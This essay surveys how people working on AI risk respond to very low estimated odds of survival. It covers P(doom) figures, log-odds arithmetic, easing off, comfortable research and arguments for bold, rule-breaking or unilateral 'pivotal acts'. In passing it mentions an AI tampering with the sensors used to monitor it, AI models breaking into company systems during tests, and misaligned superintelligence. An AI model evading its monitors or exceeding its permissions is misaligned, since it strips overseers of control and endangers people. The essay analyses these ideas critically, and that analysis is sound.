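# Hopelessness and the strategic choices of people who work on AI risk

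## Expecting catastrophe, losing hope, and the choices at stake

AI risk workers are people whose job or main volunteer effort is to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Some do technical research at AI companies or nonprofits, and others work on policy, run campaigns or fund this work. In recent years, a number of them have concluded that the catastrophe will probably happen whatever they do, and they disagree about how to act given that belief. The disagreement also matters to outsiders, because some of these people work at the companies building the systems they fear.

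The outcome that people who work on AI risk fear most usually begins with superintelligence, a system that outthinks every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025) explains the argument for newcomers in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the problem, and Soares is its president. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce systems with strange goals of their own, much as evolution favored survival and reproduction but produced animals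 that crave ice cream. They think a superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep people alive, and that people would lose a fight against it. Researchers call the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend "alignment."

Kraus thinks the case is incomplete. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or how much the world will have changed before anyone builds one. People could also cause disaster in a more ordinary way, by using powerful AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, a risk that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) discusses alongside loss of control.

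P(doom) is insiders' shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Published figures cover nearly the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes the estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, as effectively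 zero.

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies by a certain date, while Amodei's specifies neither human extinction nor a date. Some people also count the collapse of civilization as doom, or a permanent loss of human control with everyone still alive. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess." The unreliability of these estimates is a serious problem for judging how dangerous AI is, but a smaller one for understanding how AI risk workers behave, because people act on the odds they believe, accurate or not.

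### Pessimism, hopelessness and despair

Pessimism here means believing that the chance of things going well is low, and that belief may be accurate. Yudkowsky is the obvious example. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he attributed his composure to a dislike of clichéd drama, a refusal to make the end of the world a story about himself, and "a fiat decision to stay sane." He doubted that many readers could copy him. One man's account of his own mind is enough to show that a person can be this pessimistic and stay composed, but it doesn't show how common that is.

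Hopelessness means expecting a bad outcome, as a pessimist does, and also expecting that nothing one does will change it. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, contains a fictional example. Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones that trade goods, and its boss takes no interest in security. She begs Coral, a security expert, to talk to him. Coral answers that she could try but can't succeed. Coral is hopeless about the project but hardly in despair, because it isn't her company.

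A person can also hold the second half of that definition, the belief that one's own effort is futile, without being pessimistic. Ulf Graf lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son. In a comment on a 2026 essay about fear of AI, he wrote that his own work would probably not change the outcome. He also thought his son would more likely than not reach old age, partly because so many other people were working on the problem.

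Despair is an emotional state, and it doesn't always match what a person believes. *Feelings about the end of the world* (Hutchinson, 2026), the essay Graf was answering, describes how Hutchinson and her friends were taking the prospect of very fast AI progress. One person had a couple of months of low mood and depression when progress outran expectations. Another woman, who has a high expectation of doom, keeps herself calm by holding on to the thought "we will win." A commenter often feels "isolated and hopeless" when dwelling on the subject but evidently doesn't believe that effort is useless, since belonging to a community of people who work on it "pushes me to do more."

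Hutchinson's case suggests that distress depends less on the estimated probability of catastrophe than one might expect. An illness with a 1% chance of killing a friend's spouse hit her hard. She worries that because of AI her son might not live to adulthood, but about the odds she says only that she can't be confident humanity is at least 99% likely to survive. A detailed scenario of the next few years left her in tears. She has not given up, and her feelings are perhaps closer to dread or grief than to despair, but many people with far worse estimates report feeling less.

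So a finding about one of these states does not automatically apply to the other two. For instance, an experiment on sad people may reveal little about a cheerful man who thinks the odds are one in two hundred.

### What the same effort buys at different odds

Low odds seem to affect how much a person's work can achieve. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1−*p*), so 50% is 1 to 1 and 1% is 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so doubling the odds is always a step of the same length on the log-odds scale, whether the starting probability is one in a million or one in three.

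Coral uses this scale to explain why she won't help. Amber hopes that good advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that distances here are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points." Tactful advice might make success five times as likely, moving the odds against it from 1,000,000 to 1 down to 200,000 to 1, but both chances of success round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would take a project that started at 15% to about 47%.

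The graph of probability against log-odds is the logistic curve, a stretched-out S that is almost flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. If *x* is the log-odds (with natural logarithms), then the probability is *p* = 1/(1+e^(−*x*)), and the slope at any point is *p*(1−*p*). A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by approximately that amount times the slope. The slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at even odds and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 at 1%, or about 25 times less.

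| Chance of survival now | Slope, *p*(1−*p*) | Gain from a push of 0.01 in log-odds | Chance after the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.01 points | 2.0% |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 0.13 points | 26.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 points | 66.7% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 points | 99.5% |

The bottom row shows that someone who is nearly sure things will go well has exactly as little leverage as someone who is nearly sure of catastrophe.

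In September 2026 Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity in the company for "a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes this and several similar statements. If he meant one percentage point, the improvement required depends heavily on humanity's current chance of survival. Raising that chance from 50% to 51% improves the odds by 4%, while raising it from 1% to 2% doubles them.

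The curve implies that pessimists can make less difference than other people if everyone shifts the log-odds by the same amount, but those shifts vary enormously. A researcher who thinks the chance of success is 50% and shifts the log-odds by 0.01 adds a quarter of a percentage point. Another who thinks the chance is 1% and finds something that doubles the odds adds almost a full point, four times as much.

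A person can also put P(doom) at 50% and have no chance of changing the outcome. Suppose a woman thinks alignment is equally likely to be so easy that the companies will manage it without her or so hard that nobody will. Her P(doom) is 50%, but her work makes no difference in either case. More generally, this kind of uncertainty lowers the expected gain from her work. If the work would shift the log-odds of survival by the same small amount in every world she considers possible, the expected gain is proportional to *p*(1−*p*) minus the variance of the chance of survival across those worlds. Another year of research also isn't guaranteed to shift the log-odds by a fixed amount. The first few people on a problem may achieve more than the next thousand, or a field may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size.

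P(doom) is an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, not of how much anyone can change that likelihood or whether a small change is worth the effort. With 8.3 billion people alive, lowering the risk of everyone dying by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 830,000 lives in expectation.

### How the mood developed, 2021 to 2026

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of mostly anonymous invitees in a chatroom. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). He called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out "through hard work alone." He thought people could still prepare for a miracle, meaning a welcome surprise that his picture of the world did not predict, and he described this as trying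 to die "with more dignity." The preface includes a caution, prompted by the researcher Andrew Critch, that pessimism can be self-fulfilling because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try to cooperate.

The chat came out alongside a long series of debates between MIRI's staff and other researchers, which show that not everyone in the field had lost hope. According to MIRI's summary, Paul Christiano argued that AI would advance gradually and fairly predictably, and Richard Ngo was optimistic about training AI on limited tasks. Yudkowsky disagreed with both.

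On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky went further and announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity." He wrote that survival was "unattainable." He defined an action's dignity as the amount it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a minute chance earns a full point. So many readers responded with posts about their own emotional strategies for facing doom that by April 2023 a guide called *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* was collecting such material. Yudkowsky's outlook has barely changed since, and Kraus found it just as dark in the 2025 book.

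The alarm of 2026 reached a far larger public than before, and it came from people who mostly put the odds of catastrophe much lower than Yudkowsky did. In April there was an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," in a post that drew more than 110 million views, by Axios' count. Hubinger backed him publicly and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, called this "a common sentiment amongst my peers." Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

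Most of this was fear, and frightened people may still think they can do something. Some specialists also thought the fear was misdirected. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026) that the recent incidents, in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, were generally security incidents. He conceded that alignment looked much harder than his own work, but thought better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

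### Four ways to respond, and five views of them

Four kinds of behavior worry people who discuss hopelessness in this field. The most obvious is giving up, which can mean quitting, working less or caring less. A related behavior is hedonic retreat, in which a person turns to pleasant work or other present enjoyment because the future seems lost. The third is making desperate plans. These tend to be high-variance, meaning that their possible results vary widely and include some much worse than the usual course would bring. They are also often unilateral, meaning that one person or group takes a step that affects everyone without the agreement of others who share the goal. Finally, people may treat norms as expendable and lie, break the law or hurt someone, believing that ordinary rules don't apply at the end of the world.

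Strict hopelessness fits the first two better than the others. Someone who stakes everything on a desperate plan must think it has some chance of working. Behavior can also mislead in the other direction. Coxon quit his job, which could look like giving up, but he did it to raise an alarm.

People hold five competing views about what to do when the odds of avoiding catastrophe look very low. Some think that a person whose extra effort barely changes the odds may reasonably work less and enjoy more of the time left. Advocates of bold action answer that if the normal course almost certainly ends in disaster, a plan that will probably fail, or that breaks the rules, can still be the best one available. Others distrust any strategy conceived in despair, because despair makes bad plans look good. In 2022, Yudkowsky held that a realistic pessimist should act with more care than other people, since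 reckless schemes wouldn't save the world and would waste any opportunity a lucky surprise might offer. Still others think one should keep trying to win, the way a card player who is far behind looks for an "out," the unlikely draw that would still win the game.

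## The case for easing off when the odds look hopeless

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for doing less, writing about his own effort. In his April 2022 post on dying with dignity, he wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival looked to him like roughly 50%. He had partly burned himself out doing it and didn't regret it. Now that survival looked unachievable, he was taking some time off and "trying a little less hard," and he felt he could be kind to himself.

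The argument relies on the logistic curve, where the same effort does about 25 times more good at even odds than at 1%, and on the fact that people tire. Suppose a researcher faces one year in which humanity's chance is 50% and another in which it is 1%. She can work 40 hours a week in both years, or she can work 60 in the first and, because she is exhausted, only 20 in the second. The total hours are the same, but the uneven schedule does about 46% more good.

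In practice, someone working on AI risk doesn't know in which year her work will count most. If the odds might recover, she has a good reason to rest but a much weaker one to leave the field, because she would want to be there for that year.

Some people would need rest whatever the odds. In *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky called himself "one tired guy with health problems" and wrote that he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health got worse. But he was still working, as the essay's list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe shows, and he hadn't told anyone else to stop. In the April post, he called it ridiculous to think that dignity means accepting death without a fight, and wrote that people gain a little extra dignity by fighting a little longer.

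Another argument for easing off is that little time may be left. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 85 gives up a modest share of her remaining years if she spends five of them in a miserable job. If she thinks everyone will die in ten years, those five years are half of what she has left, and she may have a small child at home. Short timelines make the work a greater personal sacrifice, while low odds reduce what it achieves. Most people would not blame her for not spending her last years on a cause she considers lost.

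One reader of the April post argued for smaller goals instead, using the example of a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. He grows more pessimistic over the years, but the stakes seem too high for him to give up. The reader thought this man had overestimated what he could control from the beginning and should switch to something possible, perhaps a flying car. A safety researcher who took the advice might stop trying to save the world and try to explain one way that training goes wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher who lowers her ambitions is still in as much danger as ever, whereas the man is no worse off for giving up on time travel.

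Yudkowsky's notion of dignity also changes the goal, but it is meant to keep people working. *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short gloss on his post, observes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing at all, even when some action would still be their best option. They could change their psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, at the risk of distorting their other beliefs. Or they could aim to raise the log-odds of survival rather than to survive, a goal they can achieve however bad the odds are.

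### What a career is worth at different odds

An invented example helps show how far low odds justify easing off. Suppose a worker's whole career adds 0.00001 to the natural log-odds that humanity survives. The expected number of lives she saves is that increase multiplied by *p*(1−*p*), the slope of the survival probability *p* against the log-odds, and by a round 8 billion people.

| Chance of survival | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost if she works a fifth less |
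|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 80 |
| 1% | 790 | 160 |
| 10% | 7,200 | 1,440 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 4,000 |

At 1% she saves about 790 lives, compared with 20,000 at 50%, but 790 is probably still more than all but a few doctors save. If her effect is proportional to her hours, she would save about 160 fewer lives by working a fifth less. So someone who cares only about how many people survive can't justify an easier life just by saying that the odds are 1%. The excuse is much better at one in a million, where her entire career saves less than a tenth of a life, unless she can find work that raises the odds far more.

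The table is based on the assumption that her work helps, but safety research can backfire, for example by making a dangerous system easier to sell. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that her work lowers the log-odds by as much as it would otherwise raise them, the figure of 790 lives falls to about 160. That might be a reason to work less, but it is a better reason to work on something else.

What she would do with the time also matters. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated that the years of healthy life bought by their donations were worth only about 40% of what they had thought, because the people they helped might die soon anyway. The reader had a well-paid job and wondered whether looking for ways to prevent the catastrophe would be more worthwhile. They would "probably go into art or something" only if the chance of success were "literally 0%." Expecting the world to end lowers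 the value of most long-term projects, so AI risk work can look better by comparison even as the odds get worse. Enjoying the present is one of the few alternatives that keep their full value.

A pessimist who wants to ease off therefore needs a reason other than the odds, and sustainability is a good one. If working 60 hours a week would make her useless within two years, working 45 saves more people in the long run, whether the chance of success is 50% or 1%.

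The other possible reason to ease off is that morality may permit it. Many people think they may give their own lives and families extra weight, even when strangers would benefit more from their time. The odds matter little to this argument. If a worker may take Fridays off when working them would save 160 lives in expectation, it isn't obvious why she would have to work them to save 4,000. She could set a limit somewhere in between, but any particular limit would be hard to defend. How much a person has already given seems more relevant. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "earned a lot of dignity already," and by his count he had been doing this work for 21 years. A 23-year-old who has just started can't say that. She would have to argue that nobody owes the world such a career in the first place, which is a respectable view but doesn't depend on P(doom).

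### Quitting, spending and depression

People ease off in very different ways. Someone who quits stops contributing entirely, and their skills and contacts quickly go stale because the field moves so fast, whereas someone who works less keeps both and can come back. *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* describes two bleaker examples, one person who lies in bed all day with paralysing depression and another who spends a big tech salary on short-term pleasures.

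People can spend rather than save without it affecting their work. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, a report for *The Atlantic*, Wong (2025) described how Soares had stopped saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar explanation, adding that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money. Both men still led organizations that try to prevent the catastrophe. Wong saw the movement drifting toward fatalism, and Soares did say there was no time left for adequate technical safeguards, but Soares concluded that people should raise the alarm, and he has kept doing so. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes him as someone who "didn't move on" when the public did.

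Not saving can make financial sense for a pessimist. A dollar that earns 5% a year above inflation grows to about $4.32 in 30 years. If the saver has a 90% chance of being alive to spend it, its expected value is $3.89. With a 1% chance, it is four cents. On these invented figures, the expected value drops below the original dollar when the chance of survival falls below about 23%. A cautious person would keep saving even if their chance were well below that, because a dollar means more to someone who reaches old age with nothing than to a well-paid engineer today.

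Optimists can also conclude that they don't need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026) reports in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that Elon Musk predicted AI would make such saving unnecessary within a decade or two by creating abundance. Schrager thinks Musk is wrong about the economics, but an empty retirement account is still weak evidence of despair, since its owner might expect either extinction or enormous wealth.

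Depression is harder to classify because it can look like a decision even to the person who has it. On a web forum, someone who put P(doom) at 5% over 15 years, which they considered too low to justify cashing out a retirement account, asked what people above 50% were doing about it. A software engineer at roughly 90% over 20 years replied that the only "drastic actions" so far had been becoming too depressed to take another job as stressful as the last one. The engineer didn't want to be that miserable with only a few years left, which repeats the argument from limited time. But the engineer doubted that this was rational, and thought it would be more dignified to earn a lot of money and donate it to the organization most likely to stop or delay the catastrophe.

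This engineer still had some hope. Later in the same exchange, they placed most of it in governments coordinating in time, and they thought regulation might be enough. Despair, rather than a belief that nothing could work, seems to have made the stressful job unbearable. Someone in this position may need treatment or rest more than a better argument about expected lives.

### Comfortable work

A researcher can also ease off while staying in the field, by choosing problems that are pleasant or that show quick progress. Yudkowsky thinks most of the field does this. Defending MIRI's failed attempt at alignment in the April 2022 post, he asked whether its staff should instead have picked "easy irrelevant fake problems" that gave an illusion of progress. He was harsher in *AGI Ruin*, writing that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper.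 He asked why they would take on something much less pleasant at which they will fail if they can get funding for that. He predicted that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) tried to explain how a field gets into this state. He compared his colleagues to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagined two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and she moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers more easily. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress. Funders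 keep paying him because they can see his results but can't easily tell whether they matter. If this happens with hundreds of people, most of the field will end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

Bob isn't in despair and may be quite cheerful about the future. If Wentworth is right about him, a field can drift toward comfortable work without anyone losing hope.

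His third character, Carol, comes closer to hopelessness. She realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would hide the worst failures. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to an easier version. She finds reasons for this only afterwards, such as that the easier version will make useful progress at the margin. Carol loses hope in a research problem within a few seconds, and she may never have thought about her P(doom).

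Some commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* described researchers who avoided the hard problems. One wrote that researchers had been more honest five years earlier, when they said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would work on something else. Another had met between 100 and 200 AI safety people in two years and thought the vast majority were doing "tractable/legible/comfortable things." A third, whom MIRI had once funded, blamed MIRI's gloom, saying that when it in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that its approach to research was doomed. If so, the pessimism of a few leaders may have pushed others toward the easy problems those leaders despised. These accounts are all anecdotes, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

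Comfortable work might even be harmful. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) separated the dangers that company leaders and governments can easily understand from those they can't. He argued that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai had not moved to easier subjects himself, though he found the obscure ones discouraging. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he listed those he had tried to explain over the years and admitted to "some hopelessness" about the relevant people ever understanding them all.

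Wentworth's critics think he has mistaken good judgment for cowardice. He assumed that most researchers were looking in the wrong place, and he apologized to them for not arguing the point. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what he condemned was researchers sensibly prioritizing problems they could make progress on. Researchers need feedback to discover their mistakes, and someone who works on a theory for ten years without experiments may get none. A commenter thought the field's biggest mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning systems. Another pointed out that Wentworth and other theorists list different hard problems, so most of their lists must be at least partly wrong. A stubborn researcher could spend a career on an irrelevant problem just because it was hard.

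Leo Gao compared interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside a neural network, to the early work on neural language models. Many experts dismissed those models as shallow pattern matching that would never lead to real intelligence, and they kept saying so as the models improved. Gao thought that interpretability might likewise look like a diversion and turn out to be the path to a solution. Wentworth largely agreed, saying that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

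Much of this dispute is about time. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly can start with the tractable problems and work toward the rest. If only a few years are left, that route may be too slow, though a new theory of minds might take even longer.

Newer evidence gives some support to both sides. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work as alignment researchers. The agents proposed training methods and data for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and tested them against public benchmarks. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. This shows that work on measurable problems can make real progress. But AI agents can now do this kind of work too, so a person who chooses it mainly because the results come quickly may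 add little.

It is often hard to tell from outside whether someone is retreating or making a sound choice. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* suggests that working on the easy part first makes sense if it will help with the hard part or show whether anyone can solve it. Otherwise, the effort is wasted unless someone later solves the hard part, even though quick feedback makes it feel like progress. One reader objected that people should start with the hardest part only if they have reason to think the whole problem is solvable, can't get most of the benefit without the hard part, and can't easily check whether their plans for the easier parts will work. The reader thought all three conditions were almost never met at once.

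A researcher can ask herself the same questions. If she says her project is one piece of a larger solution, she should have some idea what the other pieces are and why hers would fit. She should also be able to describe a result that would make her drop the project.

She can learn much less from whether she enjoys the work. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* had burned out from the pressure to keep producing papers. Another had stopped chasing papers six months earlier, was much happier, and recommended spending more time on learning because hard problems require deeper understanding than short projects do. The second commenter would have stopped sooner if not for short-term grants, which require visible progress.

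## The case for bold or rule-breaking action at very low odds

Some people respond to the same low odds by taking bigger risks instead of easing off. They think a bold plan is justified if it is even slightly more likely to succeed than the alternative.

The argument relies on a threshold. Suppose humanity survives only if its efforts score at least 3 on some scale, and everyone dies at 2.9 just as they would at −10. The ordinary plan's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it reaches 3 about 0.13% of the time. A riskier plan has a mean of −0.5 but a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is 3.5 points above that mean, or 1.75 standard deviations, so despite its worse mean, the riskier plan succeeds 4% of the time, about 30 times as often as the ordinary one.

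For anyone who isn't far behind, the riskier plan is a mistake.

| Score needed to survive | Ordinary plan succeeds | Riskier plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4.0% |

With these numbers, the gamble is the better choice only if the ordinary plan has less than a 31% chance of success. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) applies the same reasoning to sports, measuring a strategy's risk by the variance of the team's final score. Underdogs benefit from higher variance. Heavy favorites tend to play conservatively, even if they score less, to rule out an unlikely comeback.

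Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a related theorem in their 1965 book on gambling. Shepp (2009) describes their problem as that of a man who owes money to the mafia and will be killed if he doesn't repay it. He can raise the money only at a casino where the odds are against him. No strategy gives him a better chance than bold play, which means staking everything he has on every bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Some other strategies do equally well.

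Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* gives formulas for the simplest case, in which each bet pays even money. A woman has 25 units, needs 100, and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where she wins 18 times out of 38. If she plays boldly, she has to win twice in a row, going from 25 to 50 to 100, so her chance is (18/38)², or 22%. If she bets one unit at a time, her chance is ((20/18)^25 − 1)/((20/18)^100 − 1), or 0.03%.

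The cautious player does badly because the casino keeps an average of one nineteenth of every unit staked, and she makes about 474 bets before she finishes, almost always with nothing. The bold player makes one or two. In this case bold play also loses less on average, 2.6 units compared with nearly all 25 for the cautious player. Someone who thinks that every year of business as usual makes an AI catastrophe harder to avoid has a similar reason to prefer one big attempt now to decades of small ones.

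### Long passes and broken rules

Soon after Yudkowsky's April 2022 post on dying with dignity, a forum essay called *down by 30* made the argument with an example from American football. A team is 30 points behind with eight minutes left, so it needs four touchdowns. The defense will gladly concede ten-yard passes. Completing them feels productive, much as easy research problems do in Wentworth's account of AI safety, but it leaves time for only one touchdown, or two with a lot of luck. The team should therefore throw long passes, even if 95% of them fall incomplete. The essay suggests that coaches rarely do this because throwing long and losing by 30 looks worse than playing safely and losing by 14.

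The author conceded that coaches often have good reasons not to chase a win, such as protecting a star player in the middle of the season. One commenter objected that no real game is one-shot, since even professional coaches care about more than who won. The author agreed but replied that AI was meant to be the exception, because if the world is ending in about ten years, people do need to play to win, and other considerations "pale in comparison to that."

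However, a long pass is a legal play, so the football comparison supports only taking chances. Anyone who wants to break rules needs a further argument.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who held no goal higher than preserving humanity, wrote that people should adopt strategies that violate moral rules if they improve the odds of success by, say, one in 100,000. An extra one in 100,000 chance of human survival saves 83,000 lives in expectation. Most people would break a promise if doing so saved that many lives, and many would do something considerably worse.

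But nobody can measure an effect that small. When someone asked how likely the commenter's own proposals were to work, the commenter admitted to being poorly calibrated on probabilities below 1%. If a violation has a one in 100,000 chance of saving humanity and a one in 50,000 chance of ruining an effort that would otherwise have saved it, it does more harm than good, and a person who can't tell 0.5% from 0.05% couldn't notice. Another commenter made a similar point, citing Yudkowsky's view that most people who estimate such effects get even the sign wrong.

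Breaking a rule also doesn't necessarily widen the range of results. A lie that is discovered may only lower the average result. Some long shots also break no rules. One reader of the same post suggested putting every effort into winning an election in a small district, then in progressively larger ones. The plan would probably fail, but the reader thought a trial would take four months at most.

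### Pivotal acts

The debate over "pivotal acts" applies this reasoning to AI companies. A pivotal act is an action by which one group, usually helped by a powerful AI it has aligned, prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes people for stretching the term to cover anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades.

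Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that humanity needs such an act. He expected that two years after one group could destroy the world with AI, five others would be able to. If the strongest groups all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere. Building a weak, safe system wouldn't prevent it either, because someone else would soon build a strong one. He concluded that someone has to use an aligned AI to do "some single very large thing," and he thought that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could do it. He gave an extreme example, which he said he didn't advocate, to show how powerful the system would have to be.

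In the same essay he wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That would be an enormous improvement to someone who thinks the alternative is the death of all eight billion, though it sounds monstrous to someone who expects things to go fairly well.

Critch had heard arguments like this from dozens of people. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he wrote that some had been joking but at least a dozen had not. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after one group had built a safe system, one of them would probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he didn't think it followed that the first group should shut the others down by force. He thought that well before the group had AGI, it would probably develop capabilities it could show to influential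 outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those people could then help regulate the technology.

Critch also worried that intending to carry out such an act could make a catastrophe more likely in the years beforehand, even if nobody ever acted on the intention. A company that planned one would have to hire people willing to take a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Other institutions would distrust it, and its own staff would begin to suspect colleagues who disagreed with the plan. If the company ever obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop it. Employees also change jobs, so rivals would hear about the plan, fear for their own safety and race harder.

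He didn't object to every use of force. He thought humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI companies were the wrong groups to plan it.

Several commenters thought Critch had missed the main disagreement. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," one wrote. People who expect to persuade the United Nations generally don't favor unilateral acts, which appeal to people who are much gloomier about persuading anyone. Another suggested that most supporters of a pivotal act would admit it has a low chance of success but think regulation has a lower one. A third doubted a premise that Critch had accepted, arguing that a safe first AGI might protect people from later ones by improving their defenses, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements.

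The argument therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders will listen. Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience, which supports Critch's view, but public alarm is still far from the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky thought necessary.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many actors should bring about the decisive change together, because he thought it was unsafe for any one of them to attempt it alone. Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears now recommend something similar. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges it extremely dangerous for a single American national project to race ahead of other countries, and prefers a global halt to dangerous AI development. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on MIRI's research to propose a treaty that would ban large-scale AI training, with an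 international body to enforce it. He acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. Such a treaty would be a bold step and is a long shot, but it would not be unilateral, since governments would have to agree to it.

### How AI risk differs from a casino

An AI risk worker with a desperate plan is rarely in the same position as the gambler in the theorem. The gambler knows her chance of winning each bet, plays alone against a fixed set of rules, stakes only her own money, and can't do worse than lose it.

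A small error in estimating the odds can reverse the advice. If the woman at the roulette wheel won 20 times out of 38 instead of 18, betting one unit at a time would give her a 93% chance of getting from 25 units to 100, compared with 28% for bold play. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that bring a gambler close to the best possible result whatever her chance of winning, even if she doesn't know it. But she still knows the rules, the target and that winning a bet helps her, while people who work on AI risk disagree about whether particular projects help at all.

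They also disagree about whether humanity is behind. Hinton's estimate implies that survival is likely. If humanity's chance is really 85%, switching to the riskier plan from the first example would cut it to about 61%, even though the same plan looks obviously right at Yudkowsky's odds.

Bold play isn't always best, even in casino games. Chen (2012) discusses a gambler whose target rises with inflation. Bold play is still optimal for even-money bets, but not always for other payoffs, although a rising target would seem to favor boldness. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play can also be suboptimal if the house caps each bet at between a quarter and a third of the target. These results don't carry over directly to AI, but they are a reason to be wary of treating "be bold when you're losing" as a law.

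AI companies and governments don't want to die either, and some of them might cooperate, but a threatening plan could turn these possible allies into opponents, as Critch feared. Boldness can still make sense against someone who is already an opponent. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* analyzes a version of red-and-black in which two gamblers compete, and finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged one plays boldly and the advantaged one timidly. In that game, as in football, the other side is trying to win from the start, so playing boldly doesn't risk losing an ally.

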